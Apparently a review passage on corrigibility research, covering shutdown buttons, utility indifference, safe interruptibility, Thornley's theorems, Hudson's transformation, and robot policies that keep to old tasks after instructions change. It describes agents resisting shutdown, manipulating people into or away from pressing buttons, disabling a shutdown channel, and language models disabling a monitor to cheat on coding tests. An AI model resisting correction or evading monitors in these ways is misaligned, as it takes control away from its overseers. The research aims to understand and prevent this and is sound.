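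Soares and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that uncertainty helps only if the agent is uncertain about the right thing. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction, expecting that they can complain if it does something alarming. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out, but it would still resist if people tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging them. The error is in the rule for learning what people want, and no amount of uncertainty within that rule will correct it.

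The human in this game can only veto the robot's action, not tell it to do something else, so the result does not show that an uncertain robot would accept a new goal. It might accept one if it took the new instruction as evidence about the value it was already trying to maximize, but its underlying objective would not have changed.

### Utility indifference

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to the switch. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, unless it didn't care whether the explosion happened.

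Soares and colleagues worked this out for a shutdown button. They give the agent one utility function, *U*<sub>N</sub>, for normal operation, and another, *U*<sub>S</sub>, that rewards shutting down once someone presses the button. The two utilities are hard to balance. If the agent expects a utility of 10 from normal work and 2 from shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the button. If it expects 20 from shutting down, it will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful. In both cases the agent shuts down properly once the button is pressed, but it still has an incentive to interfere beforehand.

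Utility indifference adds a correction to the second function. If *a* is the agent's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, its utility becomes

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

In the example with 10 and 2, the correction is 8, so the agent expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not accept any loss in its normal work to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down on command, because the correction depends only on its earlier actions and so cannot reward it for carrying on.

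But the same correction makes the agent careless about its ability to stop. Suppose it writes software for heavy construction machinery and could, with a little extra effort, make the machines respond to the shutdown button too. If it doesn't, it will do badly on *U*<sub>S</sub> when someone presses the button, but the correction makes up for the whole loss. The agent therefore has no reason to make the effort, however dangerous the machines are. This violates the condition that a corrigible agent must make whatever it builds correctable too.

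The correction also rewards a kind of self-deception. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of normal operation, given no press, rises to 10. The correction gives the agent that same value when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating expectations might fix this, but they consider the machinery problem harder because compensating the agent for its losses is central to the method.

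Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the task more generally, as designing a switch that moves an AI from one utility function to another. Shutdown is the case in which the second function rewards the AI for suspending itself. Until someone uses the switch, an indifferent agent plans as if nobody ever will. This lack of preparation matters even more for a real change of goal than for shutdown. An aircraft that planned this way would carry no fuel for a diversion, however cheap the fuel, unless its original goal required it, so it would accept a new destination but be unable to reach it.

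Even with shutdown, someone has to decide what stopping means. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should stop its machinery immediately, which could endanger people nearby, or spend days dismantling the structure. The crew of Ethiopian 302 faced the same problem after cutting power to the trim motor.

### Learning as if interruptions never happened

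The agents described so far reason about their off switch, but a simpler system can learn to avoid interruptions just by experiencing them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adjusts its policy to earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for carrying boxes in from outside drops to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers chose the right rewards, because it treats the interruptions as part of its task.

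Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior. When the operator presses the button, another policy takes over, such as one that halts the robot or backs it away from a cliff. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Some learning methods already do this. Both Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target made up of the reward *r* just received and the estimated value of the next state *s*′, discounted by a factor γ:

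$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. Suppose a corridor leads to a spot where continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and an operator forces a stop half the time. Leaving discounting aside, Q-learning values the spot at 10, because continuing is still the best action, while Sarsa values it at 5. If a detour that avoids the operator is worth 8, Sarsa learns to take the detour and Q-learning keeps to the corridor.

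Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, under the usual assumptions for such proofs. They also show that Sarsa can be repaired by having it update its table after an interruption using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. They leave open whether all methods, such as those that search directly for a good policy, can be repaired this easily.

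The proof requires that the probability of the button working start below 1 and rise toward 1 as the agent learns, because an agent that people always interrupt in the same place may never explore what lies beyond it. Some early presses will therefore do nothing, which could be acceptable in a simulator but would be hard to defend for a robot working near people.

Leike, Martic and colleagues built a small test of the idea in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). An agent had to pass through a corridor cell where it had a 50 percent chance of being stuck for the rest of the episode, but it could first take a longer route over a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which learns from the actions it takes, learned to use the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code slightly so that it learned from the forced action instead of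 the one it had proposed.

That experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and nothing in them represented an operator. But another of the tests shows a drawback of Q-learning's indifference. The agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves became random. Rainbow drank it, because it calculated its estimates as if it would act perfectly afterward. A version with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid it. Ignoring what will really happen next is useful when an operator causes it, but a mistake when the agent's own impairment does.

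Safe interruptibility covers a form of redirection as well as stopping. Orseau and Armstrong note that the interruption policy could have the robot do a task it never learned. But the operator has to supply that behavior, and the robot goes back to its old objective afterward. The agent also does nothing to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong say that a scheduled interruption, such as an hour's shutdown every night, might need a completely different solution, because people would want the robot to leave its work in good order.

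### Thornley's shutdown theorem

These models depend on particular utility functions or learning rules. Thornley asks what follows from much weaker assumptions about an agent's preferences. His agent reaches a point where it can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. These choices change only the probability of a press. The theorem makes six assumptions:

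- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options it has.
- Its preferences are consistent: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between results that it considers equally good.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose later and working backward.
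- It does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. For example, suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0. If the chance of a press is 50 percent when the agent leaves the button alone and 10 percent when it interferes, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 5 and interfering has an expected value of 9.

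An agent could avoid both kinds of interference by having no preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley's second theorem suggests that this is rare among useful agents, because an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to do a job well will often have such a preference. According to his third theorem, an agent that gives enough weight to the future will accept a worse outcome now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. Useful agents often need patience too, so the traits that make an agent useful also tend to make it less willing to shut down.

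Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, they must be sure it violates at least one of the theorems' assumptions. For each assumption, he found it unclear either whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it or whether violating it would help.

The last assumption looks easiest to give up, since designers could try to train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley thinks that would be hard to do reliably. The theorem applies only to shutdown, which he notes is narrower than corrigibility.

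### A goal built to accept updates

Hudson's corrigibility transformation covers both shutdown and goal changes. It converts almost any goal into a version that accepts updates sent through designated channels. The method first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty. Every action then comes in two versions, one that refuses any update that arrives and one that accepts it. An agent that can refuse without penalty has no reason to put effort into blocking the channel.

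The new goal then makes the agent short-sighted. It considers only the reward for its next choice, and it receives that reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out. The reward is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(i=1).$$

*Q*<sub>G</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>) is the agent's prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal over the long run if the agent refused all updates. The agent receives this amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts (*i* = 1). Because the prediction already accounts for long-term effects, the agent can still do useful work while looking only one step ahead.

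Hudson illustrates this with an agent that can walk straight to its target, past a tile that may send a shutdown request, or first make a detour to a button that blocks requests. With made-up values, the transformation works like this:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation, with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 3 | 11 |
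| Make the detour, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Make the detour, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

Before the transformation, the agent's best choice is to go straight and refuse. If designers only removed the option to refuse, the detour would become the best choice, at 8 against 3. After the transformation, the agent goes straight and accepts.

Hudson proves that this does not reduce performance before an update arrives, and that the agent will also allow interruptions partway through an action. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping that goal, and that the same action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has. Interfering with the channel must also carry at least a small penalty, because otherwise the agent has no reason to avoid it. An extended version discourages the agent from building other agents that resist correction, but it needs a list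 of the actions that would create them, and Hudson does not offer a general way to write one.

In one test, agents crossed a grid in which a designated channel sent a shutdown signal 90 percent of the time. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 percent of runs in the two versions where the channel was active, about as often as the signal came. None of the other agents reached 10 percent. Agents that could not refuse pressed the button that disabled the channel in 62 and 80 percent of runs, so banning refusal led them to interfere earlier.

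Another test changed the agent's goal. Agents earned rewards for collecting any fruit, but picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that collected only ripe fruit. In one set of runs, the transformed agent accepted the change about 98 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a standard agent. An agent that had to accept updates mostly avoided picking fruit under supervision, averaging 0.33 per run, compared with about 7.8 for the standard agent. Large rewards for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, but agents trained with them sometimes ignored ripe fruit to seek out updates.

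Hudson trained the ripe-fruit policy separately, and it took over once an agent accepted the change of goal. The test therefore shows that the agent allowed its goal to change, but not that one agent could switch smoothly from one task to another.

Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73 percent of the time when told only to pass the tests, and 1 percent of the time when given the transformed goal. They still tried to cheat in about 92 percent of cases, so the prompt made them accept oversight but did not improve their aims. Hudson expects training to instill the goal more robustly than prompting, but has not tested this on language models.

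An aviation regulator would probably find the free refusal the hardest part of the design to accept. It amounts to giving an autopilot a way to ignore the disconnect button and relying on its goal to keep it from ever doing so. If training instilled the goal imperfectly, the agent would already have the means to refuse. A separate disconnect that the agent cannot affect would reduce that risk, at least for systems not capable enough to get around it.

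### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that neither the instrumental argument nor the theorems show as much as people think. He disputes the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that would shut down on request when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He does not deny that agents may sometimes resist shutdown.

He responds to the instrumental argument by pointing out that an agent may have many goals. Staying on helps the coffee robot fetch coffee, but if it also has the goal of doing what people want, that goal may outweigh fetching coffee once they ask it to stop. A catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have. The argument therefore depends on assumptions about which goals agents will have and how they will weigh them. This is a fair criticism of the inference that catastrophe will follow, but it is less reassuring about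 ordinary tasks, where carrying on for another minute threatens none of the agent's other goals.

Thorstad's objection to Thornley's theorem starts with a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. The command changes the dog's preference, and Thorstad says the theorem covers only preferences in the absence of a command. He adds a stage in which a person can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request could change the agent's beliefs, since it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. It could also change what the agent cares about. An agent that respects people's wishes may not mind pressing buttons in general but may mind defying a request, and it would then violate Thornley's last assumption.

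Both effects depend on the agent already caring about people's wishes or welfare. Thornley argues that nobody can count on this, because human preferences are complex and engineers have little idea what goes on inside the systems that training produces. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but will not eat him. He says an agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

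The dog example also leaves out what happens before the command. A dog that always drops things when told to may still learn to run off before its owner notices. Soares and colleagues' first version of the shutdown button has this problem, since the agent obeys every press but will accept a loss to keep people from pressing it. Thorstad's own definition of the problem requires that the agent not prevent requests, so a preference that takes effect only after a request cannot be a complete solution. An agent that cared about people's wishes all along might be a complete solution, but designers would still have to build one.

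Thorstad also criticizes a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations they never met in training. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have led it to behave optimally in training. For each such function that favors shutdown in the new situation, there can be many that favor carrying on, so the agent would probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible because trained systems carry lessons over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave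 with the values it has.

He seems right that counting possible reward functions is a poor way to predict behavior. But systems do not always generalize as their designers intended. The agent described earlier, which learned to go to where the coin had been, generalized competently and still pursued the wrong goal. Experiments are needed to find out how a particular system will treat a shutdown request or a new instruction.

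### What it costs to make an agent indifferent to shutdown

Thorstad's last objection concerns the downsides of the proposed solutions, which he calls a "safety tax". Thornley has proposed agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent can prefer a good hour to a bad hour, but has no preference between an hour and a day. This differs from considering them equally good, because an agent that did so would prefer the day after any small improvement to it. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, so a larger reward for staying on longer gives it no reason to resist shutdown.

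In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, where they could press a button to make the game last longer. Training rewarded the agents for choosing at random between a short game and a long one, and then for collecting as many coins as possible in the time available. They scored close to the maximum on both.

But Thorstad shows that this measure misses a loss. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in the short game and 2 in the long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets 2, while one that chooses between them with equal probability averages 1.5. If the long game offers 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5, and the gap can grow without limit. Thorstad compares the agent that chooses at random to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they would rather not pay whether or not they are going to jail.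 This reasoning ignores that not paying affects whether they go to jail.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins an agent can expect to collect. Part of the loss is also deliberate, since they want to avoid an agent that would do anything to prolong its run. Still, much useful work involves keeping a system running, and an agent that doesn't care whether it finishes a job would be a poor choice for most of it.

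Hudson's theorem is a better answer, because the transformed agent gives up nothing until someone sends an update. It shows that the loss comes from Thornley's particular solution and not from accepting shutdown itself, though it does not refute Thorstad's calculation.

Thornley's proposal also does little to make an agent accept redirection. If the agent would run for the same length of time whether it kept its old goal or accepted a new one, the proposal allows it to prefer keeping the old one, so it may still have a reason to resist the change.

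## Robot policies that keep to the old task after the instruction changes

A trained system can also pursue the wrong goal without any motive to resist correction, as the coin-seeking agent described earlier did. It played CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left edge of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained agents on many different levels but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When they put the coin in a random place, the agents still went to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

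The agents could still dodge the obstacles, so this was goal misgeneralization rather than a capability failure such as dying or getting stuck. Formally, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new situation and its actions look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of an arbitrary rule. Moving right and getting the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favor getting the coin, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

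An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of test levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. That small difference may only mean the trained agent was better at staying alive.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze game, agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training, so it is hard to know beforehand how much variety is enough.

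The CoinRun agents had one goal, and nobody told them to pursue another. A robot that takes instructions in words is supposed to change its goal when the instruction changes, so it is a closer test of redirection.

### Instructions that make no difference

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns mostly by imitating demonstrations. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove, and many models score above 90 percent.

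In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the instructions lowered scores less than most other changes, such as moving the camera. This could mean that the models were unusually good at interpreting language or that they weren't using the instructions. To test this, the researchers changed the goal. In one scene containing both alphabet soup and tomato sauce, the models had learned to pick up the soup, and the researchers asked for the sauce instead. Across a series of such changes, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. The drop was particularly severe for OpenVLA-OFT, an open model that appears in many of these studies.

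Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, gave a robot the text "xxx" in place of an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket. The robot made nearly the same movements as before. When they took the salad dressing away, it reached for where the bottle usually stood, and when they substituted alphabet soup, it grasped the soup.

These models do use language in some scenes, however. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran OpenVLA-OFT through 21,350 simulated episodes, in many of which they replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene. The policy completed the new task 97 percent of the time in the LIBERO-Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, where each task has its own arrangement of objects that identifies it, the policy completed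 the new task in at most 1 percent of episodes and the scene's usual task in at least 97 percent. A single policy trained on all the suites showed the same difference.

Gibberish instructions had a similarly uneven effect. They made no difference on LIBERO-Object, but on LIBERO-Goal the policy fell back on a default task, such as turning on the stove, and completed the requested one in only 10 to 13 percent of episodes. This conflicts with a finding by Fei and colleagues, who gave the same model blank instructions and reported a significant drop in performance only on LIBERO's suite of longer tasks.

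Another policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, partly responded to the changed instruction on LIBERO-Object. It completed the new task in 28 percent of episodes with a swapped instruction, the usual task in 30 percent, and neither in 42 percent. A robot that responds this way may be no better for a user than one that keeps doing the usual task.

### When the scene gives the task away

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain why training can produce a policy that ignores its instructions. Let *v* be what the robot sees, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action. By Bayes' rule, the policy splits into two factors:

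$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v) \times \frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}.$$

The first factor describes what robots usually do in this scene. The second adjusts it according to how well the action fits the instruction. If every demonstration with a cabinet in view shows someone opening the cabinet, the instruction can be guessed from the picture alone, and the action adds no information about it. The second factor then equals 1, and the policy reduces to doing whatever is usual in the scene. Training doesn't correct a model that ignores the instruction, because it makes no more mistakes on the demonstrations than a model that uses it.

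Lian and colleagues also express this as a limit on information:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side measures how much information the action and the instruction share once the robot has seen the scene. It cannot exceed the right side, which measures how uncertain the instruction still is at that point. The limit is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits, if ten equally likely tasks share a scene, and zero if the scene allows only one task.

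To test the explanation, they trained a model on LIBERO without giving it any instructions and compared it with a normal one.

| LIBERO suite | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The last figure is roughly what a robot would score if it did the same task every time, whichever of the ten it was told to do. High scores on the other three suites are therefore weak evidence that a robot would accept a new goal.

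Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that another imbalance in the data pushes models toward visual shortcuts. Each demonstration supplies a long series of images and movements but only one sentence, so the training data varies far more in its images than in its language.

But a model does not always ignore a redundant instruction. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned a model on LIBERO-Goal demonstrations after painting a colored square in the corner of every image, with a different color for each task. The square was enough to identify the task, but the model still followed the instructions. It completed 92 percent of swapped instructions, compared with 93 percent for a model trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar think this happened because the base model could already use instructions, which left no errors to correct by learning from the squares. If so,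 a model given redundant cues can ignore one of them, and its earlier training helps determine which.

To address this, Lian and colleagues reward the model during training for actions that reveal which instruction it received. This raised its success rate in an unfamiliar simulated setting from 55.2 to 66.5 percent. The improvement suggests the model relied less on familiar scenery, but the experiment did not directly test whether a robot follows a changed instruction.

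### Changing the instruction after the robot has started

In the swapped-instruction tests, the robot received the new instruction before it moved, and OpenVLA-OFT nearly always followed it on LIBERO-Goal. *DERAIL* (2026) shows that the policy often fails to adapt when the instruction changes just after the robot starts moving.

The researchers tested five policies on all 90 ordered pairs of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, switching the instruction from the first task to the second at each of four moments. Three were vision-language-action models. The other two, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. At the switch, the researchers deleted any movements the policy had planned under the old instruction and cleared any memory carried over from the old task. The policy then had up to 300 steps to complete the new task.

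| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

All five policies average at least 94 percent on LIBERO when the instruction stays fixed. The study's videos run at 20 steps per second, so step 25 comes only 1.25 seconds into the movement.

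A second benchmark used a table with three colored blocks and a button. This time the researchers placed the arm partway along the path of one task and gave the policy the instruction for another. When the arm was about halfway along, the five policies succeeded in 0.4 to 9.6 percent of trials. When it was nearly at the object, four of them never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded in 0.8 percent. The arm's position was enough to cause these failures, since the policies had never received the old instruction.

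*DERAIL* calls the main problem "trajectory hijacking", in which the arm follows all or part of the path for a task other than the one requested, often, but not necessarily, the old one. In a separate count on the block-and-button benchmark, π0 completed a wrong task in 17 percent of its failures, rising to 31 percent when the switch came latest. The overall share was similar for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 but only 1 to 3 percent for the two world-action models. Most failed episodes therefore ended with no task completed.

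### Telling a robot to remain still

In the same study, the researchers also tested a verbal veto. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short demonstrations in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm did not move, mixed with 50 demonstrations of ordinary tasks. They then let the policy begin each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and changed the instruction to "remain still" after 5 to 25 steps.

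Over the next 20 steps, the length of the training demonstrations, the gripper traveled an average of 7.9 centimeters. After 100 steps, it was an average of 23 centimeters from its position at the switch, and at least 10 centimeters away in all 50 trials. The test covered only one policy, and 100 demonstrations is not many, so more training might have worked. But the result is a good reason not to rely on a sentence as an emergency stop. The command had to pass through the same network that was producing the unwanted movement, whereas cutting the power would have stopped the arm regardless of what the network had learned. Cutting the power is the kind of enforceable limit that Klein, Woods and colleagues recommended.

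Another experiment helps explain why the arm kept moving. The researchers told OpenVLA-OFT to "remain still" when it was partway to a bowl, and it picked up the bowl in all 20 trials. When they blacked out everything except the robot and the bowl, it still picked up the bowl in 17. It never did when they froze both camera images, or when they hid the robot from one camera and froze the other's image. In ordinary demonstrations, a gripper close to a bowl almost always goes on to grasp it, so seeing the gripper there may be enough to trigger the rest of the movement.

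The new instruction does reach the network. The researchers compared how π0.5 represented four different instructions early in its approach to a wine bottle and again when the gripper was close. The differences between instructions stayed at about 95 percent of their earlier size in the part of the network that processes language, but shrank to 16 to 19 percent in the part that generates movements. The measurements come from a single trajectory, although a second one showed the same pattern. As with the heading that A320 crews lost during breakouts, the system accepted the command but did not carry it out.

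### Task islands on a real arm

*Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in three policies. Just before the gripper touched an object, changing the instruction altered the arm's movement 10 to 100 times less than at the start of the approach. The paper calls a position a "task island" if a policy performs a task reliably from its usual starting point but cannot begin that task from the position.

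They mapped these islands for OpenVLA-OFT by stopping it at various points in a task and trying all ten LIBERO-Goal instructions. Every instruction worked at the start, but only one still worked by the end of some approaches. The decline was not always steady. During one task the number dropped from ten to two and then rose to four, which suggests that the arm's position matters more than how long it has been working. Switches between tasks that use the same object also tended to keep working for longer, since both tasks require the robot to approach that object.

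In simulation, the researchers switched instructions at step 30, at step 60 or after the first task was complete. Averaged over these three timings, π0.5 succeeded 26 percent of the time, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 10 percent and OpenVLA-OFT 3 percent. When the switch came at step 30, π0.5 succeeded 29.9 percent of the time, close to the 27.8 percent that a separate group reported in *DERAIL* for the same step.

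The physical tests used an xArm robot arm and a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 30 demonstrations of each of four tasks: pressing a button, putting a bowl on a plate, putting a bowl on a shelf, and putting corn in a drawer. When the instruction stayed the same, the policy completed each task 80 to 100 percent of the time. It completed the new task in 43 percent of trials when the instruction changed during the approach, and in 14 percent when the change came just before the grasp. In the failed trials, the arm either stalled or continued toward the old object.

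Those averages cover seven pairs of tasks with five trials each, and before the grasp every pair succeeded either five times or not at all, so different pairs could have given quite different percentages. The trials show that the problem exists outside simulation, but not how common it is.

The policy also did badly when the first task was already complete, succeeding 17 percent of the time. It had no old task left to continue, so persistence alone cannot explain the result. A simulated test supports the idea that the arm was in the wrong place. When the researchers moved OpenVLA-OFT's arm directly to a position from the new task's demonstrations, its success at step 30 rose from 5 to 95 percent. After a completed task, success rose only from 2 to 49 percent, partly because the first task could leave the objects out of place.

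### Steering away from the wrong task

*DERAIL* proposes a correction that needs no retraining. At each decision, the robot asks its policy for two or more movements from the same camera images, one under the new instruction and one under each instruction that might be pulling it off course. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{final}} = a_{\text{new}} + \sum_h \frac{\lambda}{d_h}\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_h).$$

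Here *a*<sub>h</sub> is the movement the policy would make for a competing task *h*, and *d*<sub>h</sub> is the distance from the gripper to the paths followed in that task's demonstrations. λ controls the overall strength, and tasks with paths closer to the gripper get more weight.

Suppose the policy would move 1 centimeter right and 4 centimeters forward for the blue block, but 5 centimeters straight forward for the red one. With a weight of 0.6, the corrected movement is 1.6 centimeters right and 3.4 centimeters forward. The policy turned in the right direction but too little, and the correction makes the turn sharper.

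The gains vary widely. On the block-and-button benchmark, π0.5 improved from 5.8 to 54.6 percent for switches about halfway through, but only from 0.8 to 14.2 percent for the latest switches. On LIBERO-Goal at step 25, it improved from 34.4 to 44.4 percent. On a real arm that had to switch between a red and a blue block, successes rose from 22 to 52 in 80 trials with each version.

This method depends on the policy moving at least slightly differently for different instructions. In the worst cases, the movements are nearly the same, so there is little difference to exaggerate. The full version also needs a list of the tasks that might interfere and demonstrations of each. A simpler version, which steers away only from the old task, doesn't need the demonstrations. It raised π0's score on the halfway switches from 6.7 to 35.4 percent, compared with 45.4 percent for the full version.

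The researchers then trained π0.5 on successful corrected runs. After one round, its success rate without steering reached 52.2 percent for switches at step 25, and it also improved at later switch times that the new data did not include. After a second round, its success rate for switches at step 60 was 37.8 percent, up from 17.8 percent originally, so most late switches still failed.

### Returning to a familiar position

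Wang and colleagues instead correct the arm's position. Their method takes a "re-entry pose" from the demonstrations of the new task, a position from which the robot can continue. If the gripper is holding the wrong object, it opens first. The method then calculates a small change to the network's internal activity that would move the arm toward the re-entry pose, and applies that change at each step until the arm gets there. After that, the policy continues without these changes.

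In simulation, the method raised average success to 61.6 percent for π0.5, 64.5 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and 47.5 percent for GR00T. On the real arm, success rose to 100 percent when the instruction changed during the approach, 94 percent when it changed just before the grasp and 83 percent when it changed after a completed task. The method is still weak when the scene changes a lot or an object shifts in the grip, and it needs separate calibration for each type of model.

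The researchers compared steering the network with using an ordinary controller to drive OpenVLA-OFT's arm to the same kind of position. A controller that headed straight for the position averaged 47.2 percent, while one that followed a hand-designed path, turning the wrist first, averaged 73.7 percent. The researchers treat the controllers as reference points because the policy doesn't produce the movement. That may be an advantage for someone who just needs the robot to change tasks, since a few seconds of conventional automation between two learned tasks did better than steering the network and is easier for engineers to inspect.

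Wang and colleagues also tested a method that exaggerates the difference between the old and new instructions, much like the simpler version in *DERAIL*. It added at most 3.6 percentage points on average, which seems to contradict the large gains in *DERAIL*. The two studies applied the idea at different stages of generating a movement, but their choice of benchmark may explain more of the gap. On LIBERO-Goal, *DERAIL*'s full method added 10 points for π0.5 at step 25, and Wang and colleagues' comparison method added about 5 at step 30. The largest gains came from the block-and-button scene, where the new instruction may still have had enough effect for the method to amplify.

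### Training robots to switch

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchVLA*, changed the training so that it included switches. They did not record any new demonstrations. Instead, they took moments from existing ones, paired them with the instruction for a different task, and gave the model a suitable movement to learn:

- If the robot was touching an object, it learned to run the demonstration backward and so put the object back.
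- If it was not touching anything, it learned to move to the usual starting position for the new task.

They also kept ordinary examples in which the instruction matched the task. They identified the moments of contact using gripper readings and GPT-4o, which examined the camera images. People who checked the labels found about 81 percent of them correct, which was apparently sufficient.

| LIBERO-Goal | No switch | Before contact | During contact | After the first task |
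|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3% | 40.7% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 40.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Model trained on switches | 93.0% | 93.5% | 50.9% | 68.7% |

On two real workstations, the new model succeeded in 75 to 99 percent of switches, but π0 failed every time the switch came while it was in contact with an object. π0 failed partly because Li and colleagues counted a switch as successful only if the robot dealt properly with the first object before starting the second task, which π0 had never learned to do. The new model completed a chain of six tasks, with a switch in the middle of each, only about half the time.

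The approach assumes that contact is a good sign of how far a task has progressed, and that running a movement backward will undo its effects. The second assumption would fail for pouring a drink or cutting bread. Still, this is the only one of the three remedies that trains the robot to clean up after the old task as well as to start the new one. Soares and colleagues raised the same issue when they asked what an agent should do if someone stops it halfway through constructing a building.

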